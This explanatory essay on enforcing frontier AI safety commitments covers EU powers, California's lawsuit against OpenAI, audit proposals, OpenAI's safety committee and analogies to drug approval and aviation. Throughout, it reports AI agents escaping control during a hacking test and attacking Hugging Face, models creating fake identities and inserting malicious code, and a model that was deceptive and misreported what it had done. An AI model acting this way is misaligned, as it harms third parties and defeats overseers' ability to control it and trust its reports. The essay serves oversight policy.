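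The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, six months after that model's release. It can require a company to reduce a risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving the regulator misleading information is also grounds for a fine. However, the AI Office doesn't have to approve a model before its release, so its strongest powers will often apply after customers already have the model.

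In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant with its rules once they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU code, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared companies from doing similar paperwork twice. But a company can sign a code without following it, and California would have had to rely on EU or federal officials to notice.

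### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's experience with a simpler law suggests a duty to publish can achieve very little. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias. They must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could post results showing severe bias and keep using the tool.

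For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that its managers still make the real decision, or might be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer with an embarrassing audit also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

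The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place. Few candidates would have known to call, because most can't tell that software has rejected them.

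SB 53 should work better than the hiring law in one respect, because it covers a handful of famous companies and journalists will notice if one of them releases a major model without a report. But a company still decides for itself whether a model is "substantially modified", and it may be the only one to know whether an internal incident was serious. California's Attorney General also depends heavily on tips, much as the city did on complaints. Judging by the hiring law, the state will probably need staff who look for violations. It will probably also need a definition of who must publish that outsiders can apply without the company's help.

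### Misleading the public and investors

Older laws against deception also apply to AI companies, whether or not they have published a safety framework. On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used two of them to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law.

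In its deception claim, the complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

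No court has tested these allegations yet. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That might be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI described its testing misleadingly. The gap between 80 and 27 is also hard to interpret until someone establishes how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

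The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus repayment of any improper gains. That amount is far below SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 100,000 misled customers as separate violations, the penalty could reach $250 million for each defendant.

Others have brought similar cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. In November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks a court order, not damages.

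Securities law also protects investors from false claims. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission a combined $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. In most securities fraud cases, an investor has to show that the company misled people knowingly or recklessly. But if the documents a company files before selling shares to the public contain an important false statement or misleading omission, buyers can sue the company even if the mistake was innocent.

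This gives a company a strong reason to be frank at that moment. Anthropic disclosed in this kind of document that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its lawyers may have influenced that disclosure as much as its safety policy did, although a company worried only about lawsuits could have described the risk without declaring that it had met the threshold.

But securities law protects people from paying too much for shares, not from dangerous models. A company that tells investors about a danger has largely done what that law requires, even if it then releases the model. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague assurances, such as a company's statement that it takes safety seriously, because they don't expect a reasonable investor to rely on them. Specific promises are easier to enforce, so they are riskier to make. When Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x"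 from one of its thresholds, it made any future breach harder to prove, whatever its reason for the change.

The public-nuisance claim against OpenAI avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the company promised. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and wants the court to order the company to remove that danger. If the state wins, a judge could set conditions for OpenAI's tests that the company can't revise on its own.

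## Independent review and the power to stop a release

A judge who sets conditions for OpenAI's tests would be acting after the harm. To stop a bad release, someone other than the product's owners has to see the findings in time, understand them and be able to act on them. AI models don't need approval from an American regulator or the EU's AI Office before release. China comes closer, since companies must file public chatbots with the internet regulator before launch, but the regulator mainly checks for political and other banned content.

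### Four possible reviewers

A company can hire an auditor, let a government institute test its model, or give a board committee the power to halt a release. A law could also require the company to get a regulator's approval before release.

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Authority | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the company picks and pays the auditor | None, unless a law, customer or insurer demands a good report | Fees for the company, and some staff time |
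| Government institute | Usually what the company agrees to | No commercial tie, but ministers control its budget | Can publish or warn, but not stop a release | Public money, and salaries that compete with the industry's |
| Board committee | Potentially everything, if staff report it | Members belong to the organisation they oversee | Can stop a release at once | Low, unless it gets its own staff |
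| Approving regulator | Can refuse approval until it sees enough | Protected by law, but open to lobbying | Complete, within its own country | Highest, because every covered release has to wait |

Government testers already find serious problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute could report this but had no power to keep a model off the market. Companies also have some control over which test findings the public sees. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that it includes outside testers' findings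 in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

Legal powers don't guarantee access either. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, the state had to keep seeking documents while OpenAI went on selling its models. If OpenAI had needed a regulator's approval, the regulator could have waited for the documents, and the delay would have cost OpenAI money. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, federal inquiries are increasing too, even as companies start to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump.

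### Frontier AI auditing

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for paid auditors. Private organisations, some of them non-profit, would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors could interview staff and would see things the public can't, such as the inside of the model, records of decisions and how the company allocates its computing power. For the medicines assistant with 6 wrong doses in 100, an auditor could read the minutes of the launch meeting to find out whether anyone had considered a delay.

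The auditors would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which a review limited to releases would not have covered.

The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived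 them about something important, so even a good audit today depends partly on the company's honesty.

An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, they propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They base this idea on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron.

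These auditors could not stop a release themselves. The plan relies on others to make audits matter, such as government departments that buy only audited systems, or insurers. That might work better for a company that sells to hospitals and armies than for one that sells mostly to consumers. Some contributors work at METR and Apollo, which already test models and might get more work if companies adopted the plan. These contributors also know better than most people what access testers lack.

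### Policies too vague to audit

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own policy only if the policy is clear enough to show what would violate it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

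A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, which suggests that the low scores weren't only due to criteria that were unrealistic for a young industry. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who decides and who checks them, where combining the best practices would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto it.

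No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Campos co-authored the study and helped write the framework its criteria build on, so this result isn't independent support for his complaint about missing risk tolerances. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, not how well they carried it out. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can identify which scores it disputes and why. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, which now requires outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances.

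### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has given a board committee stronger formal powers than most of these frameworks describe. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on certain conditions.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security issues, members must consider only the nonprofit's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The chair can't be a director of the for-profit company but can attend all its board meetings. OpenAI must notify the Attorney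 General before making any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about the agreement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt releases.

The committee has used its authority at least twice. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell reporters in November 2025 whether it had ever halted a release, according to Fortune (2025). When he had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, he said that the committee had formally requested two delays, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups critical of the reorganisation, quotes the transcript and calls this encouraging.

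Sworn testimony is better evidence than a company's blog post, but outsiders still don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the testers had found. If the committee asked for only two extra days, it would have met little resistance, and the delay would be weak evidence that it could stop a release.

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and failed to tell people about things it had or hadn't done. Management may have made the decision without the committee. Either way, OpenAI seems to have kept the promise it made after the sycophantic GPT-4o update to let bad behaviour block a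 launch.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and its members are part-time directors. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders can't tell which decisions that right covers. They also don't know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A committee that sees a model only shortly before its release would have been too late to intervene.

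The committee is also not very separate from the company. In 2025, its three members other than Kolter sat on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea of scaling policies, to its own board and to the committee. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* notes that he is one of two Foundation directors, out of 11, who aren't also directors of the company. California sued both the Foundation and the company in November, which suggests it wanted more than the committee's oversight.

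### What drug approval gets right

American drug companies have to say what would count as success before they know the results. The protocol for a large trial names the main outcome, such as deaths within a year, the number of patients, and the statistical test. The company can ask the Food and Drug Administration to agree to the design in writing, which the agency can then go back on only in limited circumstances. If the drug doesn't reduce deaths, the company can't easily switch the main outcome to a blood test on which the drug did better.

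Without this rule, a company that measured enough outcomes would eventually succeed by luck. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to work on any one outcome. If the company measures ten independent outcomes, the chance that the drug seems to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published later did, when researchers had to register that outcome publicly in advance. Other things changed over those decades, including the treatments that new drugs were compared with, but a fall from 57% to 8% is hard to explain without the new rule.

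The same rule would have changed two of OpenAI's decisions, or at least made them easier to challenge. OpenAI would have had to state a pass mark for o3's biology tests before seeing the scores. It also could not have relied on a condition about long-range autonomy that it spelled out only on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

Regulators can still reinterpret results. In 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because they seemed certain to fail, then argued from further data that one had succeeded. Outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strongly opposed approval. The FDA approved the drug anyway in 2021 because it reduced a protein in the brain, which was not the main outcome of either trial. The standard for success had at least been set in advance, so everyone could see that the FDA had departed from it.

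The comparison between drugs and AI fails in several ways. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, while a model does thousands of things and its developer keeps changing it. A model, unlike a drug, may also detect that it is being tested. Researchers can count deaths among patients, but they can't run a trial of a catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also describes a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, so a regulator might require the wrong test.

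Drug review is also slower. The agency aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, while OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. But writing down the test and the pass mark beforehand takes much less time than the rest of drug approval, and AI companies could do it now.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

A regulator can have full authority and still delegate much of the checking to the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration has long let Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf because it lacks the staff to examine every part of an aircraft. In 2017 it certified the 737 MAX, to which Boeing had added software called MCAS that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading.

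During development Boeing made MCAS much stronger, allowing it to move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Important officials at the agency didn't know about the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. An international panel concluded that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the agency.

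U.S. airlines had an excellent safety record under the same system, so delegation doesn't always fail this badly. It failed here because the product changed after the assessment and the people with authority relied on the company to tell them about the change. AI testers face a similar risk when they examine an early version of a model, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.

In one respect AI companies are less supervised than Boeing was. The aviation agency had detailed standards and could take back the checks it had delegated to Boeing, whereas AI companies check themselves and no regulator delegated that job to them. The agency also grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months, but nobody can withdraw a model from use once its developer has let the public download it. Investigators could trace the crashes to one piece of software, while researchers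 often can't tell which part of a model produced a harmful answer.

### Rewriting one sentence

When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had "significantly strengthened our protections" against the model taking harmful cyber actions. That may be true, but a reader can't tell how strong the protections are or what would have happened if they had been weaker. A binding version might read as follows, with invented numbers:

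> Before release, an auditor chosen by the Attorney General will send the finished product 3,000 varied requests for help with illegal hacking, using jailbreaks that OpenAI has not seen. If more than 8 succeed, the Safety and Security Committee must block the release until a new version passes a fresh test. If OpenAI releases the model anyway, it must pay the state all the revenue the model earns until it passes.

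| Part | In the new version |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold | No more than 8 successes in 3,000 requests |
| Consequence | No release until a new version passes |
| Verifier | An auditor the company didn't choose |
| Decision-maker | The committee, which has no discretion after a failed test |
| Penalty | All revenue from the unapproved model |

The limit of 8 is less arbitrary than it looks. If the protections really fail for 0.5% of such requests, the auditor should expect 15 successes, and the product has about a 4% chance of passing. If they fail for 0.1%, the chance of passing is above 99%. These figures assume the requests are independent.

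Without filters, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests. At that rate, about 255 of the 3,000 requests in this test would succeed, and OpenAI's filters would have to stop roughly 97% of those for the product to pass. The filters may already do that, and the test would show whether they do.

Somebody would still have to justify the 0.5% limit, and a much lower one might be right for biological weapons. The sentence also covers only people who misuse the model, so OpenAI would need another sentence for agents that break into computers without being asked. The Attorney General currently has no power to choose such an auditor, so this would take a new law or agreement. The penalty would probably be far above SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, because a company might just pay a fine that small.

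### Objections and replies

Any review that can stop a release can also delay a useful model. Delaying a model that finds security flaws would keep it from defenders as well as attackers, and people would wait longer for its other benefits. Legislators could limit the harm from delays by requiring approval only for models near a danger threshold, and by letting vetted users have the model during the review, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They could also give reviewers a deadline, but a short one might leave too little time for a proper review, as the UK institute's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 probably did.

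Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Christiano, for example, is a senior adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, but because he has joined OpenAI's committee, he now has to stay out of all the centre's model evaluations and anything else to do with OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting more auditors and letting small organisations combine their expertise. This would take years, so a new regulator should probably begin with a few models and a few kinds of harm.

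A reviewer may also come to serve the companies it reviews, which economists call capture. An auditor wants to be hired again, and an official may want a job in the industry. Even the Food and Drug Administration gets much of its money for drug reviews from drug companies, which pay it more than $4 million for a typical new application. But those fees don't let a company choose its reviewer, which seems to matter a lot. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed how factories got their pollution audits. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI model, but AI companies could pay into a similar fund.

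A strict law can mostly avoid the risk of driving companies abroad if it applies to everyone who sells in a large market, because a company could then escape it only by giving up those customers. California also has some say over OpenAI, whose nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before agreeing to move its headquarters out of the state. These safeguards work less well for models that a company trains and uses only internally, or that anyone can download from another country. Governments would need to agree on common rules for those models.

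The most troubling objection is that companies may not look as hard for problems if finding one can stop a launch, or may promise less if the law enforces their promises. There are signs that companies are already promising less. Not For Private Gain reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate, narrower framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI had committed to working with outside evaluators in its older framework, but under the new one, which exposes it to penalties under SB 53, it only "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework is still in force, but only as a voluntary commitment.

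An outside standard would prevent a company from promising less, and a reviewer who runs the tests can look for faults that the company might not. Staff will still notice faults that no reviewer thought to test for. To encourage people to report problems, American aviation usually spares pilots a penalty for many unintentional mistakes if they report them to NASA within ten days. An AI regulator could similarly go easy on a company that reports a fault before release, and heavily fine one whose records show that staff knew of a fault and kept quiet.
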